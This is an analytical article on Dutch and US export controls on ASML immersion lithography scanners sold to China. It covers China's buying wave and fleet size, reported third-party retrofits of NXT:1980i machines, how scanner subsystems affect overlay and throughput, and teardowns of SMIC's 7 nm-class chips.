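On 7 October 2022 the US government shifted from targeting single companies to restricting a whole level of chip technology. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted equipment for making advanced chips, which in logic meant the 16/14 nm generation and anything finer. From 12 October, according to the bureau, it also restricted the support that Americans could give to certain Chinese fabs. The rule largely did not affect ASML's immersion scanners. In a statement reproduced by SemiAnalysis, ASML said that its systems contained little US technology and that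 it could keep shipping everything except EUV machines from the Netherlands.

The US government therefore needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation. On 28 January 2023 ASML (2023) said it understood that governments had taken steps towards an agreement covering advanced lithography tools, among other things. The three governments never published its terms. SemiAnalysis described it at the time as a verbal deal whose only lithography restrictions were on immersion scanners. In March the Dutch government announced controls on the "most advanced" immersion scanners, which ASML took to mean the NXT:2000i and later models (*Statement regarding additional export controls*, 2023).

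The Dutch rule confirmed that reading. It appeared on 30 June 2023 in the government gazette, as Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and took effect on 1 September. Apart from machines with wavelengths below 193 nm, it requires an export licence for any scanner that meets two conditions:

1. The smallest feature it can print, calculated with a k₁ of 0.25, is 45 nm or less.
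2. Its "dedicated chuck overlay" is 1.50 nm or less. This is another name for single-machine overlay.

The first condition separates immersion scanners from dry ones. The Rayleigh criterion gives a resolution of 52 nm for the best dry scanners and 36 nm for immersion scanners. The second condition separates newer immersion scanners from older ones. ASML rates the NXT:2000i at 1.4 nm and the NXT:1980Di at 1.6 nm, so of these two, only the NXT:2000i needed a licence. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) confirmed that the Dutch rule covered the NXT:2000i and its successors but not ASML's other DUV systems.

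The rule applies to every destination outside the EU and doesn't mention China. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) called it "country-neutral". In practice, it ended Chinese purchases of the best immersion scanners. ASML warned Chinese customers not to expect these models from 2024 onwards, according to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024).

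Some deliveries continued under licence until late 2023. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (1 January 2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of a licence for 2023 shipments of the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of Chinese customers. China's fleet therefore includes some of these newer models as well as the 1980i family.

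### The NXT:1970i and 1980i

On 17 October 2023 the US government extended its controls to the next models down, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. US export law normally covers a foreign-made machine only if US parts make up more than a minimum share of its value. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) set that minimum at zero for one class of scanner from 17 November, so any US part gave the US government authority over the sale. The class covers scanners with overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, the same range the Dutch government adopted a year later.

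This control depended on the buyer as well as the machine. ASML's *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) said the company understood that the rule applied to a limited number of advanced fabs in China. ASML repeated this in its January 2024 statement, after talks with US officials. The House committee gives SMIC South, which has SMIC's 7 nm lines, as an example of such a fab. A Chinese fab outside this group could still buy a 1980i without asking the US government.

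Members of the Dutch parliament asked what the arrangement meant for national sovereignty, and ASML had to deal with two licensing systems, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. The Dutch government took over licensing on 7 September 2024, when Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) added scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm to the licensing list. The US zero-share rule does not apply when the exporting country has its own control on the same item, so ASML now applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) described this as a "technical change" with no expected financial effect.

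The Dutch requirement is formally broader than the US one it replaced, because ASML needs a licence to export any 1970i or 1980i from the EU, whoever the buyer is. But the Dutch government stressed in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that it would judge each application separately and that the requirement was not an export ban. It expected nine applications at first and then five a year. China alone took about 90 immersion scanners in 2024, so a single licence probably covers many machines.

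Later accounts often confuse these steps. TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025) summarises a think-tank report that describes the less advanced immersion scanners as restricted only for specific entities. That was the US rule in 2023, but every sale has needed a Dutch licence since September 2024. The American Enterprise Institute writes that Dutch controls did not cover advanced immersion scanners and measurement tools until September 2024. The gazette shows that licensing of the most advanced immersion scanners began a year earlier, and the September 2024 list contains no measurement tools.

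### The rules since December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the next US rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), on 2 December 2024, and it appeared in the Federal Register three days later. According to ASML (2024), the rule added measurement equipment and software to the restricted technologies and more fab locations to the US list. The American Enterprise Institute reports that it restricted licences for software that could reconfigure DUV machines for multipatterning. The same package also curbed exports to 140 Chinese companies, including more SMIC subsidiaries, according to The Edge Malaysia (2024).

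The rule also extended US authority to equipment made abroad, but it exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government therefore decided whether ASML could ship an immersion scanner to a newly listed fab. ASML said that such exports could be affected if the Dutch government reached a similar security assessment. The Dutch foreign ministry replied that it shared the US concerns but every country makes its own assessment.

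The Dutch government replaced its list again with effect from 1 April 2025 (Staatscourant, 2025) and once more that November. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) shows that scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less have moved to the EU's common control list, while the 1970i and 1980i class remains under national control. The November list also covers equipment that raises the throughput of either class by 1 percent or more, certain inspection and overlay-measurement machines, and software that optimises mask patterns for DUV lithography. The throughput clause matters for upgrades because a fab that can't buy another scanner may try to get more wafers from the ones it has.

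By late 2026 the position was as follows:

| Scanner | Single-machine overlay | Licence | Can Chinese fabs buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | any | required | no |
| NXT:2000i and later | 1.50 nm or less | required across the EU | no new deliveries expected since the start of 2024 |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | required by the Dutch government | yes with a licence, except for advanced fabs |
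| Older immersion models, such as the NXT:1950i | above 2.40 nm | not required by the Dutch rule | yes |
| Dry scanners | any | not required by the Dutch rule | yes |

The third row matters most for 7 nm production. The AI Futures Project confirms that China could still import the NXT:1980Di in 2026. It also says the controls have cut firms such as SMIC off from new ASML immersion scanners, which is consistent with the exception for advanced fabs. It is less clear how the Dutch government has treated each fab that the US added in December 2024. The MATCH Act, which would bar all immersion sales to China, was still before Congress in late November.

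### Why rules for named fabs let machines through

A licence application under the Dutch rule must name the end user, and according to the 2023 explanatory note, the government wants to check in advance who will use a machine and for what. Whether a licence is granted depends on the buyer, much as it did under the US rule. Under a countrywide ban, nobody would have to judge whether a particular fab was advanced.

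Governments had a reason to consider who was buying immersion scanners. The House committee calls these machines "node-agnostic" because fabs need them for older chips as well as advanced ones. Refusing them to all of China would also restrict the production of ordinary chips for cars and appliances. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended its 2022 rule as a "scalpel approach" that interfered with trade no more than necessary.

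The weakness is that the list of restricted buyers can be out of date. The committee describes SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn as part of a network of fabs that work with Huawei. All three were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five equipment makers between 2022 and 2024, but the US government added them to its restricted lists only in December 2024. An investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen owns SwaySure and Pengxinxu. It also owns Pengxinwei, a Huawei-linked logic fab that the US had listed two years earlier.

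Sales by Lam Research, a US maker of etch and deposition machines, suggest how quickly purchases can shift between Chinese companies. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to Chinese companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million. By the committee's account, its sales rose by about $2 billion to Chinese companies that the US government restricted later. The committee infers that new buyers may have replaced the old ones. It doesn't accuse Lam or any other equipment maker of breaking the law.

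A buyer can also move a machine, or use it for something other than its declared purpose. SMIC has many fabs, and the US control on the 1980i covered only the advanced ones. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese foundries might resell equipment or whole production lines without permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that such transfers already required authorization, and that equipment makers typically have staff at the fab helping to operate the machines. On-site staff are a real safeguard for scanners, which need frequent attention from ASML, but they are less effective when a fab keeps a scanner where it is and changes the chips it makes.

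Allied companies also remained free to sell to many firms on US lists. In 2024 ASML earned $2.98 billion from Chinese companies that were on a US restricted list at the time of sale. That was about a quarter of ASML's total sales to China, which the American Enterprise Institute puts at nearly $12 billion. Tokyo Electron earned $1.23 billion from such companies, while the three US equipment makers together earned only $786 million. These figures include all products and services, and one of the lists restricts only investment, so the totals don't show how many scanners went to advanced fabs.

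They do show that listing a company affects suppliers that have to obey the list. The three US firms' sales to already restricted companies fell by 56 percent between 2022 and 2024, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to them more than tripled. The committee also acknowledges that China's capacity for advanced logic chips has grown only to a limited extent since the US listed SMIC in 2020. It concludes that the controls should cover all of China and that allies should adopt them too.

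### The buying wave of 2023 and 2024

The committee compared ASML's data on sales to China with the worldwide totals in its annual report. China's share of the machines sold rose steeply in both immersion and dry lithography:

| Share of ASML's unit sales that went to China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography machines | 36% | 52% | 64% |
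| All lithography machines, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China's share of ASML's revenue was lower, at 36 percent in 2024, because China bought none of the expensive EUV machines. In December 2024 ASML expected China to bring in about 20 percent of its sales in 2025. The share was 24 percent in the first quarter, and ASML's chief executive then forecast a little over 25 percent of system sales for the year. China's spending at all five equipment makers rose 66 percent between 2022 and 2024, to $38 billion, and its share of their combined revenue rose from about 25 percent to 39 percent.

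As the rules changed, Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i dropped to zero. Buyers who lost access to the best immersion scanners evidently bought the best ones still available. The committee says many of the 1980i machines were "purportedly" for fabs making older chips. It adds that SMIC and others can use them to make 7 nm chips, though apparently with much lower efficiency and yield.

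Fear of further controls was probably only part of the reason. Some equipment makers told the committee that customers elsewhere had cut their investment in 2023, which let them ship Chinese orders that had been waiting since 2021 and 2022. China's share of dry machines also rose, from 36 to 64 percent, even though the Dutch rules didn't cover them. Chinese firms were building a lot of capacity for older chips, which needs both types of machine.

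Backlogs and ordinary expansion don't explain the whole pattern, because the share rose faster for immersion scanners than for dry ones. Buyers who expected to lose access to the 1980i also had good reason to order early. The US government had already restricted the model for some fabs in 2023, and the NXT:2000i and its successors had just disappeared from the Chinese market. The sales data can't separate these motives, because a scanner bought for a new 28 nm fab and one bought in case of further restrictions are recorded the same way in ASML's accounts.

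### How large is the fleet?

The four available figures for China's stock of machines range from 90 to 1,400, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| about 90 | immersion scanners that ASML sold to China in 2024 |
| about 180 | immersion scanners that China imported from 2021 to 2024 |
| about 350 | immersion scanners in operation in China in November 2026 |
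| about 1,400 | ASML machines of all kinds in China |

The first figure is the most reliable. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide in 2024, of which 129 were immersion scanners and 245 were dry machines. Multiplying each number by China's share gives 90 immersion scanners (70 percent) and 157 dry machines (64 percent), for a total of about 247.

The AI Futures Project writes that China imported about 180 "DUV machines" between 2021 and 2024. This must mean immersion scanners, because China acquired more than 180 DUV machines of all kinds in 2024 alone. The committee's percentages support this reading. If ASML had sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in both 2022 and 2023, China's shares would have been about 34 and 58 machines. Adding the 90 from 2024 gives 182 in three years. Worldwide sales were probably lower in the earlier years, which would leave room in the total for some purchases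 in 2021. On these figures, about half of the four years' imports arrived in 2024.

The third figure comes from *Lithography War*, an article by a pseudonymous lithography engineer with 30 years in the industry (@lithos_graphein, 2026). It estimates that 350 immersion scanners are in operation, worth more than $25 billion in total, or about $71 million each. That price is plausible, since the American Enterprise Institute values the 90 machines bought in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, or $56 million to $78 million each. The article doesn't break the total down by model, owner or year, so the figure is an informed estimate.

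If China imported 180 machines from 2021 through 2024 and has a fleet of 350, the other 170 must have arrived before 2021 or after 2024. ASML sold 131 immersion scanners worldwide in 2025. If China took between a third and a half of them, and sales continued at that pace in 2026, it would have added roughly 85 to 125 machines by November 2026. That leaves 45 to 85 from before 2021, which is reasonable for a country that had been building fabs for two decades. The two estimates are compatible, but China's assumed share of sales in 2025 and 2026 is a guess, and a total of 300 or 400 would fit the evidence almost as well.

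Counting machines from other makers would change the total little. ASML had 98.7 percent of the immersion market in 2024 and Nikon had the rest, according to market data that the AI Futures Project cites. Even at the American Enterprise Institute's lower figure of 90 percent for ASML, Nikon could add only a few dozen machines.

The figure of 1,400 is much larger because it includes dry machines. The total is credible, since about 247 DUV machines arrived in 2024 alone. But it is a poor measure of 7 nm production, and treating it as comparable to the other three figures overstates the number of machines relevant to that production by a factor of four.

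### Logic, memory and older chips

Only some of the 350 machines are in fabs that make advanced logic chips, and the four figures don't separate these from the machines at memory makers and in fabs for older chips. SemiAnalysis wrote in early 2023 that SMIC had more than a hundred DUV machines, but that number includes dry ones and covers all of SMIC's fabs. SemiAnalysis also listed more than a dozen other Chinese firms with DUV machines, including memory makers, foundries for older chips and makers of power electronics.

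The timing of the rules suggests that advanced logic fabs received relatively few of the newest machines, at least officially. From November 2023, ASML needed a US licence to supply the 1980i to the advanced fabs covered by the US rule. The 90 or so machines sold in 2024 would therefore have gone mainly to memory makers and fabs for older chips. Some may also have gone to foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, where SMIC and Huawei would not be able to use them.

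The two largest Chinese memory makers are important buyers. Yangtze Memory (YMTC) makes flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers. ChangXin Memory (CXMT) makes DRAM, the working memory of computers, and plans to expand into high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI processors need. YMTC was among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five equipment makers between 2022 and 2024, although the US put it on the Entity List in December 2022. CXMT was a customer of four of the five. Its sister company in Beijing, which was not on any US list, was a customer of all five. According to the committee, CXMT and the sister company support each other's work.

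The evidence that these companies stockpiled scanners is weaker. The committee's leaders wrote to the equipment makers that China as a whole was "stockpiling" chipmaking equipment, and the American Enterprise Institute makes the same claim about DUV machines. Both YMTC and CXMT had a motive, since US rules already restricted equipment for flash memory with 128 or more layers and for the denser kinds of DRAM. But being a large customer doesn't show that a company keeps machines in storage, because memory makers continually upgrade their fabs and use immersion scanners in normal production. There is no reliable public count of the scanners either company holds in reserve.

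SemiAnalysis argued that China could reassign DUV machines from memory and other fabs to SMIC if it wanted much more 7 nm capacity. Immersion scanners are flexible enough for that. But an AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory as well as a logic chip, and some assessments that the committee cites treat China's output of that memory as a main limit on its AI processor production. Taking scanners from CXMT, a memory maker, would ease the shortage of logic chips but worsen the shortage of memory. Fabs for older chips are a more likely source, although Chinese industry would then lose some of the ordinary chips that those fabs make.

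## What is done to an old machine to improve it?

A fab that can't buy a better scanner can still work on the ones it owns. Accounts of this work often don't distinguish between four activities. Maintenance keeps a machine running at its rated performance. Refurbishment returns a worn machine to its original specification. An upgrade takes it beyond that specification, usually with parts or software from a later model. Dismantling a machine supplies parts for others.

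The American Enterprise Institute writes that Chinese fabs upgraded legally shipped machines to make chips that previously needed EUV, and elsewhere calls this refurbishing. Much of what it describes is multipatterning, which changes the sequence of masks, films and etches but not the scanner. It also mentions software that could "jailbreak" a DUV machine for multipatterning, but a standard NXT:1980i can expose a wafer a second time without being unlocked. The institute's example of a repurposed machine is a scanner designed for 28 nm that SMIC has been testing for finer chips. That scanner matches Asia Times's description of a new machine from the Chinese maker Yuliangsheng, so it is probably not an old import.

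### The ordinary trade in old scanners

Lithography machines last for decades. According to *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023), an article on ASML's website, about 95 percent of the machines ASML sold over 30 years were still in use. More than 5,000 were running at the end of 2022. Since 1997, ASML has bought back machines from its PAS 5500 line, which launched in 1991. According to ASML's *Refurbished systems*, the refurbished range now includes early models of the NXT family, to which the 1980i belongs.

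Engineers refurbish a machine by taking it apart into modules, repairing and testing each one, and reassembling them. ASML then sells the machine with a new warranty and says it meets all its original specifications. While refurbishing a machine, ASML can also upgrade it by improving its overlay and throughput or converting it to a different model. Suppliers also refurbish individual components. Neways' *Refurbishment of ASML lithography control units* describes how the company restores scanners' control cabinets to as-new condition and requalifies them to the latest specifications.

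The trade is small. ASML refurbishes around 30 machines in a typical year, 20 to 25 of them from the old PAS lines. If the 5,000 machines in use were 95 percent of those sold, only about 260 had gone out of use in three decades. Few of those can have been recent immersion scanners, so dismantled machines probably yield few modern stages or lenses.

Upgrades at the customer's site are also routine. ASML offered to upgrade the NXT:1970Ci to the level of the 1980Di, and it also offered an upgrade path for earlier NXT models and an optional alignment sensor that further improved overlay (ASML, 2015). ASML says the NXT:2000i's modular design allows upgrades from previous generations. Fitting newer parts to a 1980i is therefore technically ordinary work for ASML's own engineers. In China, however, export rules let ASML maintain the machines but not improve their overlay or raise their throughput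 by more than 1 percent.

### The Financial Times report

In *China is retrofitting older models of ASML's DUV machines*, Eleanor Olcott reported for the Financial Times in December 2025 that Chinese fabs had turned to others for such upgrades. Her sources were anonymous people familiar with the matter. The summary in OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines* names the NXT:1980i as the main older machine the fabs rely on.

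*China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (Fudzilla, 2025) is the fullest retelling. According to the sources, fabs that make advanced smartphone and AI chips fitted their machines with better wafer stages, lenses and alignment sensors. Third-party engineers installed the components at the fabs, which got them from the secondary market outside China. The sources said the upgrades had raised the output of AI chips and reduced some of the cost, delay and yield loss from multipatterning.

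ASML replied that it complied with the law and did not support upgrades beyond what the law permits. The reply covers only ASML's own conduct, not whether other engineers did the work.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* adds control subsystems to the list of parts and says that some parts came from dismantled machines. It says the work took place within the preceding year at several fabs, including SMIC's. It also says that a like-for-like replacement is hard to tell from an upgrade. If wear has worsened a scanner's overlay from 1.6 to 2.0 nm, a new part of the original type may bring it back to 1.6 nm. The fab would see an improvement, but the machine would only have returned to its specification.

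SMIC and Huawei both run 7 nm lines on older ASML machines, but Fudzilla says it is unclear whether both obtained the full set of components. Neither Fudzilla nor Tom's Hardware reports how many machines the fabs upgraded, or the overlay and throughput before and after the upgrades. Both retell the same article, so neither independently confirms it. Fudzilla also dates the withdrawal of licences for the NXT:2050i and 2100i to September 2024, although ASML had disclosed a partial withdrawal on 1 January 2024.

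### How the parts work together

The effect of a new part depends on its place in the exposure cycle. Raaijmakers describes the cycle from a talk by the ASML engineer Bart Paarhuis:

1. The scanner clamps a wafer to one of its two tables.
2. An alignment sensor finds marks on the wafer and compares their positions with reference marks on a plate beside it. A level sensor maps the height of the wafer's surface.
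3. The two tables swap places, which brings the measured wafer under the lens.
4. Sensors in the same plate read marks that the lens projects from the mask. The scanner now knows where the mask is relative to the plate, and so relative to the wafer.
5. The mask and the wafer sweep past the slit of light, field by field, while the scanner measures the next wafer on the other table.

The scanner finishes a wafer every 13.1 seconds at 275 wafers per hour and every 10.9 seconds at 330. Measurement and exposure must each fit into that interval, so speeding up only one may not increase throughput.

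### Stages and sensors

The wafer stage accelerates, scans and turns back for every field. These movements shake the machine, which flexes at the scale of nanometres, so each field lands slightly off target, by an amount that differs from row to row. The NXT:2050i has a stiffer stage with built-in damping, which Paarhuis said cut these errors by more than half.

Better stages also raise speed. The 2050i's stronger motor helped raise its rate from 275 to 295 wafers per hour. Faster stages account for much of the ASML NXT:1980Fi's rate of 330 wafers per hour. Its matched-machine overlay is 2.5 nm, the same as the 1980Di's. If lithography limits a fab's output, raising five scanners from 275 to 330 wafers per hour adds as much capacity as buying a sixth scanner that runs at 275. If the upgrade only reaches 295, it takes about 14 upgraded scanners to add that much.

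The table that holds the wafer also matters, because a wafer clamped to an uneven surface bends. ASML attributes part of the 1980Di's overlay performance to a flatter table, and the 2050i's table also resists wear better.

The alignment sensor corrects a different error, the deformation of the wafer by deposition, etching and clamping. The scanner has to measure the wafer's current shape to place a new pattern on the old one. Measuring more alignment marks gives a more detailed picture of that shape but takes longer. The NXT:2000i measured 28 marks per wafer at 275 wafers per hour, and could have measured only 20 at 295. ASML sped up the scans and shortened the route between marks, so the 2050i measures 55 at the higher speed.

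Reading each mark more reliably also helps. Films on top of a mark can weaken or distort its signal at one colour of light but leave it clear at another, so the ASML NXT:2100i reads marks in more colours than its predecessor.

The level sensor controls focus. Heights on a wafer can differ by up to 1,000 nm, and an out-of-focus field prints lines of the wrong width. The ASML NXT:2050i maps the surface with ultraviolet light, which makes the reading less sensitive to the films underneath, and measures more points near the wafer's edge. A better level sensor mainly makes line widths more accurate, so the overlay figures don't show its benefit.

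### Lens and light source

Matched-machine overlay is worse than single-machine overlay because lenses differ from machine to machine, so a better-corrected lens should help most when wafers move between machines. ASML's figures are consistent with this. The 2100i, which has a new device for correcting lens distortion, improved on the 2050i by 13 percent in matched-machine overlay and by up to 10 percent in single-machine overlay. New sensors and software contributed to both gains.

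Lenses also absorb some of the light and warm up, which distorts the image during a run. The 1980Di already has a sensor that measures the distortion and movable lens elements to correct it. Better control of this heating is one reason the 1980Fi can run faster without losing overlay accuracy.

It is unclear which parts the Chinese fabs replaced. Fudzilla mentions improved "lenses" and Tom's Hardware mentions "optical elements", terms that could mean anything from a small component to the whole projection lens. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* describes Zeiss projection lenses in a Chinese-made machine.

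Neither account of the upgrades lists the light source. Its power limits how fast the machine can scan, because every point of the resist needs a fixed dose of light and a faster scan leaves less time to deliver it. Nikon's NSR-S635E uses a 120-watt laser and a scan speed of 900 mm per second to reach 275 wafers per hour. A fab that fits a faster stage may need a stronger laser or a more sensitive resist to get the full benefit.

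The light source also affects how rough the lines are. Laser light produces speckle, a random pattern of bright and dark spots. For the 2050i, Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton supplied a pulse stretcher, which lengthens each laser pulse so that more of the speckle averages out. In self-aligned patterning, smoother mandrels produce straighter spacers, but overlay stays the same.

### Control software

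Many of the overlay gains in ASML's scanners came from software, such as a new correction algorithm or a way to take more measurements, according to *Lithography*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Its author, an anonymous lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphien, is probably the same person as @lithos_graphein, since the pseudonyms are almost identical.

Paarhuis gave the example of the pellicle, a thin foil that protects the mask from dust. As the mask accelerates, air pressure bends the foil, which shifts the image by 0.5 to 1 nm. The shift reverses when the scan direction does. ASML wrote a model that predicts the bending from the mask's movement and corrects the exposure, leaving an error of 0.1 to 0.2 nm. This correction matters most for matching immersion layers to EUV layers. A fab that uses only immersion scanners would probably gain less, because two exposures in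 the same scan direction repeat much of the same shift.

Changing a scanner's settings can also improve one kind of performance while worsening another. Paarhuis said that raising throughput is "quite easy" because the scanner can spend less time measuring the wafer or bringing it to the right temperature. Overlay and focus then get worse. An upgrade is valuable because it can improve speed and precision at the same time.

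### How much is there to gain?

The performance of ASML's newer models sets a ceiling on what a retrofit could plausibly achieve. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* lists overlay of 2.5 nm on a single machine and 4.5 nm between matched machines for an older model. Upgrading a 1965Ci to match the 1980Di's 1.6 and 2.5 nm would improve single-machine overlay by 0.9 nm and matched-machine overlay by 2.0 nm. Upgrading a 1980Di to match the 2100i's 0.9 and 1.3 nm would improve them by 0.7 and 1.2 nm, and would require improvements to nearly every part described above. A fab that replaced only the stage or only a sensor should expect a fraction of that gain.

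Upgrades can make each exposure faster and place it more accurately. None changes the wavelength or, in these models, the numerical aperture, so the finest pitch one exposure can print stays the same and a dense layer needs as many masks as before.

### Why retrofits are hard

In a scanner, one very stable frame holds both the lens and the grid plates that encoders on the wafer stage read to measure its position. Another encoder tracks the mask's stage relative to the lens. How accurately the scanner positions the mask relative to the wafer depends on all these readings and on the stiffness of every part between them. A replacement stage bends and vibrates differently from the old one, so engineers have to calibrate it again against the lens and the grid. The most a 1980i can gain is 0.7 nm in single-machine overlay, and a calibration error of half a nanometre would cancel most of that.

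The machine also has to match the fab's other scanners so that one can print on top of another's work. The fab does this by comparing each scanner with a reference wafer. A retrofit changes the scanner's pattern of errors, but wafers already in production carry layers printed with the old pattern. The fab has to correct for the difference or keep those wafers on other machines.

Software is another obstacle. Lithos Graphien writes that ASML could lower a scanner's overlay performance by remote update and restore it later. @lithos_graphein says the scanners generate machine data that ASML uses to develop its machines but that even the fabs running them can't see. An outside engineer would have to tune a new part without that data. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times says that a dismantled machine may lose its reference points and need the vendor's software keys to recover them. This is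 plausible, but the columnist gives no example.

Asia Times also repeats a claim that a Chinese firm took apart an ASML DUV machine, couldn't reassemble it and called ASML for help. The only source is an October 2025 social media post by Brandon Weichert, an editor at The National Interest, and nobody has verified it. Even if true, it wouldn't contradict the Financial Times report, because taking a whole machine apart to copy it is a different job from replacing a stage with the help of experienced engineers.

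Retrofits also take scanners out of production. If the work and recalibration stop a scanner for a month, increasing its throughput from 275 to 295 wafers per hour makes up the lost output in about 14 months, while increasing it to 330 does so in five.

### Better machines or better process?

Chinese fabs didn't need upgraded scanners to reach 7 nm. AnandTech reported that ASML's target for 7 nm processes was an on-product overlay of 3.5 nm, with the scanner contributing up to 2.5 nm. The 1980Di met that target as sold. TSMC's N7 entered volume production the same year the NXT:2000i came out, so TSMC must have developed it largely on earlier models. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022, about three years before the Financial Times reported the upgrades.

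SMIC's later N+3 process is more demanding. The earlier calculation for a cut at its 32.5 nm pitch assumed an on-product overlay of 2.4 nm, ASML's target for 5 nm processes. A fab can approach that figure with a better scanner or by reducing the errors that come from the rest of the process, such as warping during etching and deposition. If the two kinds of error are independent, their squares add:

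on-product overlay² = scanner overlay² + process error²

ASML's two targets then imply process errors of about 2.4 nm at 7 nm and 1.5 nm at 5 nm. The formula gives these on-product figures for different scanners:

| Scanner and its overlay | With 7 nm-level process errors (2.4 nm) | With 5 nm-level process errors (1.5 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1980Di, exposures on different machines (2.5 nm) | 3.5 nm | 2.9 nm |
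| 1980Di, exposures on the same machine (1.6 nm) | 2.9 nm | 2.2 nm |
| 2100i, exposures on different machines (1.3 nm) | 2.8 nm | 2.0 nm |
| 2100i, exposures on the same machine (0.9 nm) | 2.6 nm | 1.7 nm |

An unmodified 1980Di meets the 2.4 nm overlay target if the fab reduces process errors below the 7 nm level and keeps each wafer on the same scanner for its critical exposures. If process errors stay at the 7 nm level, even a 2100i misses the target. Keeping each wafer on the same scanner improves overlay almost as much as upgrading the whole fleet to the 2100i's standard.

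Reducing overlay error leaves much more room for constant errors in a cut. At 32.5 nm, with the other errors unchanged and a limit of one incomplete cut in a million, an on-product overlay of 3.5 nm leaves 0.9 nm for constant errors, 2.9 nm leaves 1.6 nm, and 2.2 nm leaves 2.3 nm. Upgrades could therefore noticeably improve the yield of N+3, but so could better process control.

The formula separates the scanner from the process more cleanly than is possible in a real fab. A better alignment sensor is part of the scanner, for example, but it also corrects for wafer warping caused by the process. ASML measures single-machine overlay by printing test marks in two layers and comparing their positions, and this test includes little of that warping. New sensors may therefore improve overlay more on real wafers than in the rated figures.

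Experts tend to credit China's advanced chips to process skill and to the machines as sold. @lithos_graphein credits them to the Western tools China's fabs could still buy and to operating principles that most Western fabs won't follow. CSIS credits the 7 nm chips to ASML machines that China stockpiled before the restrictions. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, relays an estimate that 270 ASML scanners in China can make 7 nm processors. So many capable machines would be hard to explain if 7 nm production depended on scarce retrofit parts.

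Fudzilla reports that China's newest production lines use newer machines, the NXT:2050i and 2100i, which ASML shipped before the licences ended. Better overlay on those lines could therefore come from the machines' original equipment rather than upgrades.

The reported upgrades are more likely to explain part of the recent growth in output and yield than to explain how China can make 7 nm chips at all. Even if all of China's roughly 350 immersion scanners ran at 275 wafers per hour and upgrades raised them to 330, the gain would equal 70 additional scanners, fewer than the 90 or so that China bought in 2024. A gain of that size, a fifth more exposures per machine, would matter more to SMIC's most advanced fabs because they can't openly buy new immersion scanners from ASML.

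## What chips have been made this way?

SMIC publishes no dimensions for its 7 nm-class processes, so most public knowledge of them comes from teardowns. A laboratory buys a phone or another device, takes out the processor and cuts it open. TechInsights, which works from Ottawa, identified all three of SMIC's generations this way. In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published the first teardown from a rival laboratory in Oregon. Their findings, with those of other analysts for the newest chip, give this sequence:

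| Chip | Year | SMIC process | Silicon area |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinerVa bitcoin miner | identified in 2022 | N+1 | not given |
| Huawei Kirin 9000S | 2023 | N+2 | 107 mm² |
| Huawei Kirin 9020 | 2024 | N+2 | about 140 mm² |
| Huawei Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | N+3 | about 140 mm² |
| Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro | 2026 | N+3 and N+2 | two dies of 121 mm² each |

### How a teardown works

The laboratory first removes the packaging and photographs the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Analysts can recognise processor cores and blocks of memory in the photograph, measure their areas and compare them with those of an earlier chip.

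The laboratory then cuts thin slices out of the die and images them in an electron microscope. A slice across the transistor fins also shows the even-numbered wiring layers end-on, and a slice across the gates shows the odd-numbered layers, which run at right angles to the even ones. The laboratory measures a pattern's pitch over many repeats. X-ray analysis identifies the materials, which can also expose mistakes. It showed that one SemiAnalysis slice, whose odd arrangement of fins looked like an unknown kind of logic, had been cut from a neighbouring memory block. TechInsights has also measured the electrical behaviour of single transistors, in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis*.

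Turning pitches into a density takes one more step. Designers assemble logic from standard cells, small circuit blocks of equal height that sit in rows. Ahmad and Wagner, who led the SemiAnalysis teardown, use the Bohr metric. It gives a weight of 60 percent to a simple logic gate, the two-input NAND, and 40 percent to a scan flip-flop, a much larger cell that stores one bit. The densities they report for N+3 and for TSMC's N6 fit a single formula:

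density = 1.474 / (gate pitch × cell height)

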